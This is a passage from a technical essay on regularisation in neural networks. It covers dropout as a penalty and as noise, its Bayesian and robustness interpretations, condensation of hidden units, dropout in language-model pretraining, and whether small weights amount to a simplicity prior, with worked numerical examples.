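When dropout also acts on the inputs or on earlier layers, the noise passes through a non-linear function before it reaches the output. The average output under dropout then no longer equals the output of the full network. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, show that the penalty can then be negative and can depend on the labels, neither of which happens in linear models.

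Their example is a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, all weights equal to 1, no biases, and δ = ½ on all four nodes. For the input (1, −1), the full network outputs 0. Under dropout, it outputs 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16, and 0 otherwise. If the target is 8, the squared error of the full network is 64 and its average under dropout is 54, so the penalty is −10. If the target is 0, the full network has no error and the average under dropout is 6, so the penalty is +6. No prior can behave like this, because the penalty changes sign with the label even though the weights and input stay the same.

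Unlike weight decay, the dropout penalty for a deep ReLU network does not change when the inputs are rescaled, or when one layer's weights are multiplied by some factor and another's are divided by it, with the biases adjusted to match.

Helmbold and Long also compare how the two penalties grow with depth, and report that dropout's can grow exponentially while weight decay's grows linearly. Their result concerns a network with K inputs, all equal to 1, and n units in every hidden layer, whose equal weights fit a target y exactly. With d layers of weights and δ = ½, the dropout penalty on the squared error is

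y² × [(1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/n)^(d−1) − 1]

With K = 10, n = 100 and a target that doubles with every layer, the dropout penalty is about 148 for five layers and about 213,000 for ten, while half the sum of squared weights goes from 15.6 to 25.7. With the target fixed at 1, the dropout penalty rises only from 0.14 to 0.20, so the exponential growth comes almost entirely from the growing target. The theorem does establish that dropout penalises large outputs, which a deep network can produce from small weights while adding little to the weight decay penalty.

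For realistic networks, researchers approximate the penalty. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, apply Wager and colleagues' quadratic approximation to every hidden layer. Their penalty multiplies each unit's squared activation by how strongly the network's outputs respond to that unit. For classification, it gives most weight to classes with intermediate predicted probabilities. Unlike an L2 penalty, it measures how stable the predictions are on the training examples. The formula leaves out a term that can be negative, so it cannot reproduce the reward in Helmbold and Long's example.

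### The noise that averaging removes

Training draws one random mask per example at each step instead of computing the averaged loss, so each update uses the gradient of the averaged loss plus a random error with mean zero. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) bases a theory of dropout in large networks on the same split, into the gradient of a penalty and a noise term.

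To measure how much the noise matters, Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as language models on two standard collections of text, averaging the loss over k dropout masks per example at each step. This leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k. Performance on validation text became clearly worse as k grew, which would not happen if only the penalty mattered. Even at k = 32, though, the network overfitted less than one trained without dropout, so the penalty also had an effect.

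They then restored the noise by taking the difference between the gradients for two independent masks, which has mean zero, scaling it to make up the missing variance, and adding it to the updates with k = 4. This recovered the performance of ordinary dropout, which is strong evidence that dropout's benefit in these models came partly from noise. That noise effect is implicit, even though dropout itself is added deliberately.

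Linear regression shows why the noise need not die out. Suppose that two predictors are identical, that the outcome is always 2 when both equal 1, and that δ = ½. The averaged loss is smallest when both coefficients are 2/3. When the mask keeps both predictors, the model predicts 2.67, which is too high, and the update lowers the coefficients. When it keeps one, the model predicts 1.33, which is too low, and the update raises that predictor's coefficient. No coefficients are best for every mask, so the updates never stop. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the best coefficient for each does not depend on which others are kept, and the noise vanishes at the solution.

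Clara and colleagues proved this in general. Under gradient descent with dropout and a small fixed learning rate, the expected value of the coefficients converges exponentially fast to the solution of the averaged loss. The coefficients keep fluctuating around that solution whenever every predictor is correlated with at least one other and no predictor is a linear combination of the rest. The remaining variance shrinks with the learning rate. Averaging the coefficients over all training steps removes it, though more slowly. In *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024) showed that the fluctuations converge to a limiting distribution that does not depend on the starting point, and used it to construct confidence intervals.

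Whether dropout acts as a penalty also depends on where the mask enters the calculation. Clara and colleagues studied a simplified dropout that computes the gradient of the full model and then masks it. When least squares has a unique solution, this version converges to it, with no penalty and no leftover noise. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026) connects ordinary dropout to random gradient masking in large residual networks. Together with the 1/r in the penalty for one hidden layer, this suggests that dropout at a fixed rate acts less like a penalty as networks grow. This extrapolates from limiting cases and would not apply where dropout acts on a narrow layer.

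### Can a penalty replace dropout?

If a single L2 penalty described dropout well, training with that penalty should give a similar network. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, using networks of several widths and depths trained with dropout to recognise handwritten digits. The gradient of the ordinary loss is not zero at the end of such training, so they looked for the L2 strength at which the penalty's gradient best cancelled it.

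The best L2 penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient. Retraining the networks from the same starting weights with this penalty in place of dropout did not restore test performance. The fitted strength rose steeply at high drop rates in narrow networks, while in wider ones it was generally smaller and either flat or falling. The smaller values in wide networks are consistent with the 1/r in the formula, although noisy gradients or incomplete training can also cause a poor fit.

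Penalties that depend on the data do better. Wei and colleagues equalled dropout's performance in language models by combining their approximate penalty with matching noise. In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) left out the noise and trained a seven-layer vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on CIFAR-10.

| Method, drop rate 0.2 | Accuracy |
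|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout in the feed-forward layers | 85.1% |
| Arora and colleagues' penalty in the feed-forward layers | 86.0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues' penalty in the feed-forward layers | 86.1% |
| The same, plus a penalty on the attention layers' values | 86.4% |
| The same, but with the attention penalty on the queries | 83.9% |

The first four results are within about one percentage point of each other, and each varied by roughly half a point between runs, so they are better evidence that the penalties matched dropout than that they beat it. Adapting Arora and colleagues' formula to the attention layers cut accuracy to between 47% and 61%. The formula treats each unit separately, whereas attention multiplies signals together.

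The penalty of Agrawal and colleagues also differs slightly from the averaged loss. Their derivation does not scale up the surviving units, and the penalty simplifies to δ²/2 times the squared size of the quantities that a layer computes. They also multiply each penalty by a separate strength. Their experiment therefore shows that a tuned, data-dependent penalty can replace dropout in this classifier. The penalty may not work in the same way as dropout, especially since the noise was important in Wei and colleagues' language models.

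### Dropout as Bayesian inference

Dropout was designed to approximate, with little computation, an average over all the networks that can be made by deleting units. Gal and Ghahramani gave this idea a formal Bayesian version in 2016. As Clara and colleagues summarise it, training a deep network with dropout amounts to variational inference, in which a simple distribution over the weights approximates an intractable posterior. An engineer can leave dropout on after training, run the network several times on the same input, and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

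This has the same form as Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights. For a single weight, the simple distribution puts probability δ near zero and 1−δ near some value m. Give each of the two peaks a small width s, and let the prior be Gaussian with standard deviation τ. The KL divergence from the prior is then approximately

(1−δ)m²/(2τ²) + ln(τ/s)

plus terms that hardly depend on m or s. Only the first term changes as m changes, so minimising the total amounts to training with dropout and ordinary weight decay.

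Real dropout has no width around its two values, so s is zero and the second term is infinite. With s = 0.001 and τ = 1, the term is already 6.9 nats per weight. The total is therefore useless as a description length or as a bound on the marginal likelihood, and it cannot provide an Occam factor. Hinton and van Camp's method can reduce this term by adjusting the noise in each weight, but dropout at a fixed rate cannot.

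Dropout's measure of uncertainty has a related weakness, because it need not shrink as data accumulate. In a linear regression with one predictor, a least-squares coefficient of 1 and a drop rate of δ = ½, dropout fits a coefficient of ½, and each mask turns it into 0 or 1. The standard deviation across masks is therefore ½ for any amount of data. The standard deviation of a proper posterior would fall, say from 0.1 to 0.01 with 100 times as many observations. The spread under dropout depends on the drop rate and the size of the coefficient, and does not measure how much the model has learned.

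Adjusting δ during training could fix this. Agrawal and colleagues cite Concrete Dropout, a Bayesian method that learns the drop rates by gradient descent. In the one-predictor example, the spread would match the posterior's at a drop rate of about 1% for the original data and 0.01% for the larger data set, the same 1/n decline that keeps the estimate consistent.

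## Dropout as training for robustness, and whether it makes a network simpler

Dropout is a poor approximation to Bayesian inference, but in regression models it has an exact justification as the best defence against an adversary who can corrupt the inputs in a particular way.

### A game against an adversary

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between a statistician and an adversary. The statistician chooses the coefficients of a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, to minimise the average negative log-likelihood. The adversary tries to maximise it by multiplying each predictor by random noise. The noise must average one, lie between 0 and 1/(1−δ), and be independent of the data and of the noise on the other predictors. With δ = ½, the adversary can therefore set a value to zero or double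 it, but cannot inflate the values on average.

Of the kinds of noise the adversary can choose, dropout noise raises the expected loss most. If a linear regression predicts 2 for an outcome of 2, for example, half the squared error is zero without noise. The table shows how much three kinds of noise raise it on average.

| Noise on the predictor | Average of half the squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability | 0.50 |
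| Anything from 0 to 2, with equal probability | 0.67 |
| 0 or 2, with equal probability | 2.00 |

The proof relies on the loss being convex in the noise. Moving probability from the middle of the range to its two ends, while keeping the mean fixed, can only raise the average of a convex function. The adversary therefore uses only the values 0 and 1/(1−δ), and because the mean must be one, the probability of 0 is δ. With several predictors, the same argument applies to each in turn.

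This worst-case choice is the same whatever coefficients the statistician picks, so it makes no difference whether the adversary moves before or after seeing them. The statistician's best reply is to minimise the loss averaged over dropout noise, which is dropout training. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy.

### What the guarantee covers

For any distribution that the adversary could produce from the training data, the fitted model's average loss is no higher than its dropout training loss. With δ = 0.1, this limit holds for independent errors that leave each input between zero and 1.11 times its recorded value and cancel out on average. Blanchet and colleagues mention that the US Census Bureau and other statistical agencies sometimes multiply figures by noise to protect privacy, which produces errors of this type.

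The guarantee does not apply to many other changes. It does not cover an instrument that reads 10% high, because that noise averages 1.1 rather than 1, or two sensors that fail together, because their errors are not independent. It also holds only for the outcomes in the training set, so it does not extend to a new case with a different outcome, even one from the same population.

The guarantee therefore does not ensure good predictions on ordinary new data, and Blanchet and colleagues do not claim that it does. They note that, whatever the value of δ, the adversary's options will generally not include the process that generated the data. This means an analyst cannot choose δ by making the set of options large enough to include that process.

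They choose δ by asking how often the training loss exceeds the population loss, meaning the average loss of the true parameters over the whole population. After maximum likelihood, this happens about half the time in large samples. With dropout at a fixed δ it happens almost always. To get a chosen probability in between, δ has to fall with the number of observations n:

δ = c/√n, with c = zσ/μ

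Here z is the normal quantile for the chosen probability (1.645 for 95%), σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one observation, and μ is the rate at which dropout raises the average loss as δ moves away from zero.

For example, in a linear regression with standardised predictors, a noise variance of 1 and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1, σ is 0.71, μ is 0.5 and c is 2.33. The rule gives a drop rate of 23% for 100 observations and 2.3% for 10,000. In practice the analyst has to estimate σ and μ, because μ depends on the true coefficients.

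This rule makes the training loss a cautious estimate of the population loss, which is a different goal from predicting as well as possible. It also penalises more heavily than a fixed prior would, because with standardised predictors the equivalent L2 strength grows roughly as c√n. Under Knight and Fu's conditions, the estimates still converge to the true coefficients, but their bias is about as large as their standard errors.

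Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to dropout on the hidden units of certain networks with one hidden layer. The guarantee is harder to interpret in this case because the adversary corrupts the network's internal signals rather than its input data.

### L1 and L2 penalties as defences

Other penalties have similar justifications. Suppose that the adversary adds noise to each input value instead of multiplying by it, and that the noise is independent, with mean zero and variance at most s². In linear regression, the expected squared error on each observation rises by the variance of the prediction, so the adversary uses all the variance allowed. Half the sum of squared errors over n observations then rises by

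(ns²/2) Σ β²

This is an L2 penalty with λ = ns², so λ is 1 with 100 observations and noise of standard deviation 0.1. For neural networks, Bishop showed in 1995 that small additive noise acts approximately as a penalty on the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. That penalty is closer to a classical roughness penalty than an L2 penalty on the weights is.

The L1 penalty protects against a more organised attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor let the adversary see the fit and shift each predictor's whole column of n values by a vector of length up to c. The worst shift pushes every column in the direction that lengthens the vector of errors, so that its length becomes

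‖errors‖ + c Σ |β|

Minimising this gives a lasso solution with λ equal to c times the length of the residual vector. If c is 0.5 and the residual vector has length 10, λ is 5.

Dropout, L2 and L1 all guard against errors, but of different kinds. Dropout guards against proportional errors, L2 against additive random errors, and L1 against additive deliberate errors.

### Four thermometers

Protecting against corrupted inputs can conflict with preferring few parameters. For example, suppose a model predicts an outcome from a thermometer reading of 1, in standard units, with a weight of 2. If we add more thermometers that always give the same reading, we can split the weight equally among them. The table shows the penalties for one observation, with δ = ½ and λ = 1.

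| Thermometers | Dropout | L2 | L1 | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |

With one thermometer, dropout turns the prediction of 2 into either 0 or 4. With four, each has a weight of 0.5, which training doubles when the thermometer is kept, so the prediction equals the number kept. Its mean is still 2, but its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, and dropout's penalty falls with the variance. An engineer who expects sensors to fail would want all four thermometers. Selecting by AIC would leave only one, because the other three don't improve the fit and add 3 to the parameter count that AIC penalises.

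All the rows describe the same function as long as the thermometers agree, so the penalties fall and the count rises without any change in the function. The effective degrees of freedom are more informative. With k identical thermometers, dropout at δ = ½ multiplies their total effect by k/(k+1), so the fit has 0.5 degrees of freedom with one thermometer, 0.8 with four and 0.99 with a hundred. Extra copies weaken the shrinkage, but the fit never has more than one degree of freedom.

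L2 matches dropout in this table only because the copies are inputs. Copying a hidden unit in a ReLU network lowers the dropout penalty but not the L2 penalty.

### Co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to stop units from co-adapting. *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, a blog post from the Princeton machine-learning laboratory LIPS, explains that co-adaptation occurs when two units representing highly correlated features end up with opposing weights. Their contributions mostly cancel, and the small difference that remains helps to fit the training set. Such a pair is unstable, because a slight change in the data can make the two units behave very differently. Dropout switches units off at random during training, so neither unit can reliably cancel the other.

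An example with a linear model supports this. Suppose two predictors are nearly identical and both equal 1 on some observation. Weights of 10 and −8 give a prediction of 2, and so do weights of 1 and 1. With δ = ½, the dropout penalty is 82 for the first pair and 1 for the second. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 gives the same values, so dropout is not the only way to discourage large weights that offset each other.

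The claim is less certain for deeper networks. Helmbold and Long proved that dropout can lead to negative weights even when the correct output is a positive multiple of the inputs. They argue that using negative weights in this way is itself a form of co-adaptation.

A small network shows how a negative weight can help. Suppose that the inputs are (1, 1), the target is 2, the network has no biases, and dropout with δ = ½ acts on the inputs only. Without negative weights, the network is linear on these inputs, and the best it can do is an average squared error of 1.33 over the masks. Now add together the outputs of two hidden units:

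max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The second unit outputs zero when x₁ is present and replaces x₁ when the mask removes it. The network therefore outputs 2 whenever at least one input survives, and its average squared error is 1, which comes entirely from the mask that removes both inputs. However, on the unmasked inputs it outputs 1, which is further from the target than the linear network's 1.33.

The second unit is useful only because of what the first one does, so the two are co-adapted. But the second is a backup for the first, whereas the two units in the blog post cancel each other. Dropout discourages units from cancelling each other, at least in linear models, but it can encourage them to act as backups for each other.

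### Hidden units that line up

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found that dropout tends to make the incoming weights of many hidden units point in the same few directions, which they call condensation. A layer of 1,000 units that point in only five directions can compute no more than a much narrower layer, so a network with many parameters may still compute a simple function.

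Their explanation starts from the averaged dropout penalty, which for dropout on the last hidden layer is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions of the units. Suppose that two units together have to output 1 on one training example and 2 on another. Three ways of dividing the work are

| First unit's contributions | Second unit's contributions | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 |
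| 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 |

The penalty is lowest when both units make the same contribution. If part of one unit's contribution points away from the target, the other unit has to cancel it, which increases the penalty on both.

Zhang and Xu also proved a result for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and an extra linear term. Suppose such a network fits the training data exactly. A tiny change to its weights can then keep the exact fit and lower the penalty if either of these conditions holds:

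- The function switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require.
- Two units that face the same way have their kinks at different points in the same inner gap between data points.

Dropout therefore tends to merge kinks, which an L2 penalty does not do because it depends only on total bending. In this respect the dropout penalty is closer to a count of kinks, and so to AIC, even though it favours many units over one.

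They trained a network of 1,000 smooth tanh units on a few points, starting from weights at a scale where ordinary training hardly changes their directions. Without dropout, the directions stayed near their random starting values and the fitted curve oscillated between the points. With dropout, the units clustered in several directions and the curve was smoother. The penalty seems to be the cause, because adding it to the loss without random masks also made the units line up, while noise from training on batches of two examples did not have this effect.

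One test used data from a network with two tanh units, which has six free parameters. A network of 1,000 units trained with dropout predicted well once it had more than six training examples, while the same network without dropout predicted badly. The large network thus behaved like a six-parameter model. But the true function was a tiny network of the same type, so this was close to the best case for dropout.

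Evidence from larger tasks supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu counted how many directions they needed to closely match every unit's incoming weights, and found that dropout reduced this number relative to the number of units. Networks trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits reached 79% accuracy with the plain loss and over 88% with either dropout or the explicit penalty.

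They also found that dropout led to flatter minima, where changing the weights raises the loss less. In principle, flatness lowers the classical penalty for complexity, because a flatter minimum gives a wider posterior and so a larger Occam factor. But multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the curvature of the loss without changing the function, so flatness measured by curvature is an unreliable guide to the function's complexity.

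Condensation does not always happen. Zhang and Xu give the example of a data set with a single point, where each unit's contribution is just one number. Units with quite different weights can then contribute equally, so the penalty does not push their weights to line up. The theory also covers only squared error and dropout on the last hidden layer, although the experiments go beyond these cases.

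### Language models trained without dropout

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout, which suggests that it does not improve every network by making it simpler. The drop rate was 50% in 2012 and 10% in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020. The developers of LLaMA, released in 2023, do not report using dropout.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout should be left out when a language model passes over its training text only once. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text, and Pythia, which learns to predict the next token, in versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They either left dropout out or applied it at 10% or 30% to the attention and feed-forward layers. Some Pythia models used "early dropout", which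 stops after the first 35% of training and which earlier work had proposed to reduce underfitting.

The models trained without dropout did best on every measure:

- They had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models more often gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, on a test of 67 grammatical phenomena.
- The BERT models answered questions about a passage better after further training on that task.
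- The BERT models were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, again after further training.

Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a drop rate of 15% did less damage than 30%. All the models used dropout in the further training for the two BERT tasks, which went over its data two or three times, so the comparison covers only the first, single-pass stage.

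Liu and colleagues attribute the result to a single pass over the text causing hardly any overfitting. The theory of regression models is consistent with this explanation, because dropout at a fixed rate keeps distorting the fit when there is little overfitting left to prevent. At this scale, with 10 billion observations and c = 2.33, the c/√n rule gives a negligible drop rate of about 0.002%. This number is only suggestive, because the rule was not derived for transformers and tokens are not independent observations.

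They also hypothesised that dropout prevents a model from relying on any one set of features, so the model stores several independent copies of each fact. To test this, they took facts that BERT could complete in several phrasings, swapped the answers, and tried to edit the models to give the new answers. With enough training, the models without dropout were easier to edit using MEND, a method that turns the gradient for a new fact into a targeted change of weights. With ReFT, which changes the model's internal signals instead, dropout made no significant difference.

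The MEND result is what one would expect if editing requires finding and changing several copies. The evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues did not locate or count any copies. The models without dropout were also better language models in general, which might itself have made them easier to edit.

The hypothesis fits the thermometer example, where splitting an effect among copies lowers the dropout penalty. But independent copies of a fact would not make a model simpler the way aligned hidden units do. Identical units can be merged into one with no loss. With two separately learned versions of a fact, a model might answer differently depending on how a question is worded, so a compressed model would have to keep both versions or choose one.

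### The dispute over compressibility

One way to define a simpler network is as one that can be compressed more. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that deep learning has no good way to favour simpler models, apart from limiting the number of parameters. One commenter replied that regularisation does this, and that an L2 penalty is a Gaussian prior on the weights. The post's author answered that dropout, unlike L1, does not make models more compressible, and was unsure about L2.

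Other replies defended dropout with two arguments. The first was that a network which works without a given parameter doesn't need it, so dropout should make networks easier to prune. The post's author doubted this because dropout resembles averaging many smaller networks, and they weren't sure such an average would be easier to prune. The second argument was that L2 and dropout are both complexity priors and therefore compress the model.

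The second argument is too strong. Dropout's penalty does not correspond to any proper prior, even in logistic regression. The L2 penalty does correspond to one, but it accounts for only part of a weight's description length, and in a network with normalisation layers it may not distinguish between functions at all.

The pruning argument is better, but it depends on what "more compressible" means. Dropout can make a network easier to prune by making it more redundant, but the pruned network is not necessarily smaller than one trained another way. For example, if a model uses 100 identical thermometers with a weight of 0.02 each, one can delete 99 and multiply the last weight by 100 without changing the prediction. This shrinks the model by 99%, but only to the size of the one-thermometer model, which cannot shrink at all.

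A fair test would be to train the same network with and without dropout, prune both to the same final size, and compare their accuracy. The post's author asked whether anyone had shown that dropout makes networks easier to prune or distil (train a smaller network to imitate them). No one who replied named a specific comparison, though one commenter had pointed to a collection of papers on sparsity. Filan and colleagues studied clusterability, which is how cleanly a network divides into groups of strongly connected units. By the post author's account, their results varied a lot, but L1 generally made networks slightly more clusterable than L2 or dropout did.

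The author later called the original statement "horribly sloppy" and clarified in the post that regularisation favours models that are easier to approximate but does not reduce the computation needed to run them. This fairly describes dropout, since a layer of aligned units takes as much computation to run as any other layer of the same width until someone merges the units.

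## Whether small weights amount to a simplicity prior

An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on a network's weights. Predictions depend on the function that the network computes, so what matters is the prior that the weights induce on functions. It would be a simplicity prior if a function's probability fell as its complexity, on some stated measure, rose. People who say that small weights favour simple functions may mean any of three things:

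- The cheapest network for a simple function has smaller weights than the cheapest network for a complicated one.
- A network with random weights is more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complicated one.
- Training usually ends at a simple function.

The network that represents a function with the lowest weight penalty may be so unusual that random weights almost never produce it, and gradient descent may not find it either. Claims about which functions small weights can represent, which functions random weights tend to produce, and which functions training finds therefore need separate evidence.

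### Program length and weight norm

The most general measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function or prints a string. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million, because no much shorter program prints it. No algorithm can compute K in general. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives each function a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so every extra bit of program halves the probability.

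Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a direct link between K and the size of the weights. The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again, gain one position of working memory on each pass, and stop when a designated output turns positive. Every weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step t, up to some maximum size. For any power q of at least 1, the smallest possible value of Σ |w|^q for a network that computes a function is then approximately

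t^q × K / log₂ K

and the ratio between the two tends to 1 as K grows. The L2 penalty is the case q = 2 and the L1 penalty is the case q = 1.

The power q hardly matters, because every non-zero weight is at least t in size and so adds at least t^q to the sum. The sum divided by t^q is therefore at least the number of non-zero weights. In the networks with the smallest penalty, nearly all the non-zero weights have size t, so the two are almost equal. Under these rules, an L2 penalty on such a network amounts to a penalty on the number of non-zero weights, as in subset selection.

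### Both halves of the proof

One half shows that a network with few non-zero weights has a short description. If it has k of them, a programmer can describe it as follows:

1. Delete every unit that has no non-zero incoming weight. At most about k units remain, however many there were before.
2. Record the position of each non-zero weight. The rows take only a few bits per weight, and each column takes about log₂ k bits.
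3. Record the values. The number of bits per weight does not grow with k, because the weights come from a fixed list.
4. Add a program of fixed length that runs any network from such a description.

The total is about k log₂ k bits. The shortest program for the function, which is K bits long, cannot be longer than this, so k must be at least about K / log₂ K.

For the other half, Musat builds a network that small by encoding the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. In a b × b matrix with k entries equal to t and the rest zero, the positions of the non-zero entries can encode any message of log₂(b² choose k) bits. For long programs, this approaches log₂ K bits per non-zero weight, even though every non-zero weight has the same value.

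The network then has to read its own weights. It keeps one pointer to a row and one to a column, and on each pass through the loop it reads a single entry. The hidden unit for row i computes

max(0, Wᵢⱼ + t rᵢ − t)

where Wᵢⱼ is the entry in the current column and rᵢ is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. The unit outputs the entry if its row is the current one, and zero otherwise. This reader needs only about 11b non-zero weights, a number that becomes negligible beside k. A fixed set of further weights writes the bits into working memory, decodes them and runs the resulting program, by simulating a general-purpose computer. The loop is essential, because the same small reader has to visit every entry.

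The two halves converge slowly. For a program of a million bits and t = 1, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. Musat's construction uses about 375,000, and would still need roughly 160,000 with the best choice of matrix size.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Solomonoff's prior adds K to the negative log-likelihood, while the smallest weight norm is proportional to K / log₂ K, so the penalty strength has to make up for the division by log₂ K. Musat proves that it can if the penalty on each non-zero weight is ln C nats, where C is the length in bits of the shortest description of the model and the data together. In the limit of increasingly complex tasks, minimising the penalised loss then compresses the data as well as the MAP estimate under Solomonoff's prior, though the two methods may select different functions.

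In the convention used here, this gives λ = 2 ln C / t². If C is a million bits, the penalty is 13.8 nats per non-zero weight, and λ is 27.6 for t = 1 or about 2,760 for t = 0.1. A rough guess at C is enough because a tenfold error changes λ by only 17%.

This resembles BIC, whose penalty would be 6.9 nats per parameter for a million observations. But BIC's logarithm comes from the precision of each parameter's value, whereas Musat's comes from specifying the position of each non-zero weight. Common practice differs from both, because keeping λ′ fixed with an averaged loss doubles λ when the data set doubles, while Musat's rule would raise the penalty per weight by at most about 0.7 nats.

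Musat also bounds the error rate on new data, and the bound does not depend on the size of the network. If a network with t = 1 and 1,000 non-zero weights, all equal to 1 or −1, fits 100,000 training examples perfectly, the leading term of the bound is about 10%. The bound also includes a term proportional to the norm, whose constant the theorem does not specify.

### How far the theorem reaches

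The result concerns the network with the smallest penalty, and the constructed network is nothing like those that training produces. For a million-bit program, it makes more than six million passes through its loop to read its own weights, then decodes and interprets what it has read. Musat notes that the theorem does not cover training dynamics.

It also does not cover ordinary transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so no single one can run every program.

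The fixed step t prevents the rebalancing that turns an L2 penalty on a ReLU unit into |v|‖w‖, because a weight cannot shrink below t without becoming zero. Number formats used in practice have no effective floor of this kind. For example, bfloat16 can hold non-zero numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, and a weight of that size adds practically nothing to an L2 penalty. With t that small, Musat's bounds would still meet, but only for absurdly long programs, because the fixed parts of the construction use weights of size 1. For real networks, the theorem is better evidence about penalties on the number of non-zero weights than about weight decay.

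### Circuits

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, obtains a similar result for residual networks without loops. He measures complexity by the number of gates in a circuit that combines the binary digits of the input using AND, OR and NOT. Such a circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, so its size depends on the permitted error ε. As ε shrinks, the number of gates grows as ε^(−γ), so if γ = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many gates.

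Jacot proves upper and lower bounds that tie this growth to a complexity measure on the network's parameters, but the bounds do not quite match. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising the network's measure could produce a circuit of a million gates when a thousand would be enough.

The measure is not the one that weight decay penalises. In a simplified form it is

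R = Σ |w| × (how strongly the output responds to w)

which is an L1 penalty that weights each connection by its influence. It comes from a calculation about pruning. If one deletes connections at random and scales up the survivors, keeping the influential ones more often, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a hundred thousand or a billion. The rigorous version replaces the influence with a more cautious bound on it.

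When γ is above 2, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. Jacot hopes that this near-convexity will help prove that training can find small circuits. Ongie and Parhi showed that the L2 penalty of a deep network lacks this property. Jacot's bounds also contain a smoothness term, so the measure depends on more than the amount of computation. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold can be computed with very few gates, yet its complexity under this measure is infinite.

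### Formulas

For functions of yes-or-no inputs, the correspondence can be exact. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one combination of conditions, and the output is "yes" if any unit's combination holds. Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning a list of AND clauses joined by OR. The rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", for instance, is

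(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

Variables appear four times in this formula, and the corresponding network has four non-zero weights in its hidden layer. The smallest number of non-zero weights that can compute a function is therefore exactly the length of its shortest formula. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use the same correspondence to follow a network from its random start through training.

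### What random weights compute

A prior on weights gives every function f a probability P(f), the chance that random weights drawn from the prior compute f. Unlike the smallest norm among networks that compute f, P(f) adds up the probability of all those networks.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) by sampling ten billion random networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions appeared many times in the sample, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common had a probability of about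 1%.

The common functions were simple ones. The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 output bits and measured how well the string compresses by finding repeated patterns, which is known as Lempel–Ziv complexity. The probabilities respected a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where K is now this measurable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b do not depend on the function. The general theory behind the bound does not prove that networks have a bias. It predicts only that any bias will favour simple outputs, so the evidence for a strong bias is the sampling itself. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

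*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a bias towards a cruder kind of simplicity. Networks with random weights favour functions that give nearly the same answer to every input, and in very wide networks this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers. These networks are untrained, so gradient descent cannot be the source of the preference, a point that Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues develop in *Neural Redshift* (2024).

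### A bias towards each simple function is not a bias towards simplicity

It would be easy to conclude that random networks mostly compute simple functions, but this does not follow. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The total probability of all functions of complexity K is roughly

2ᴷ × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

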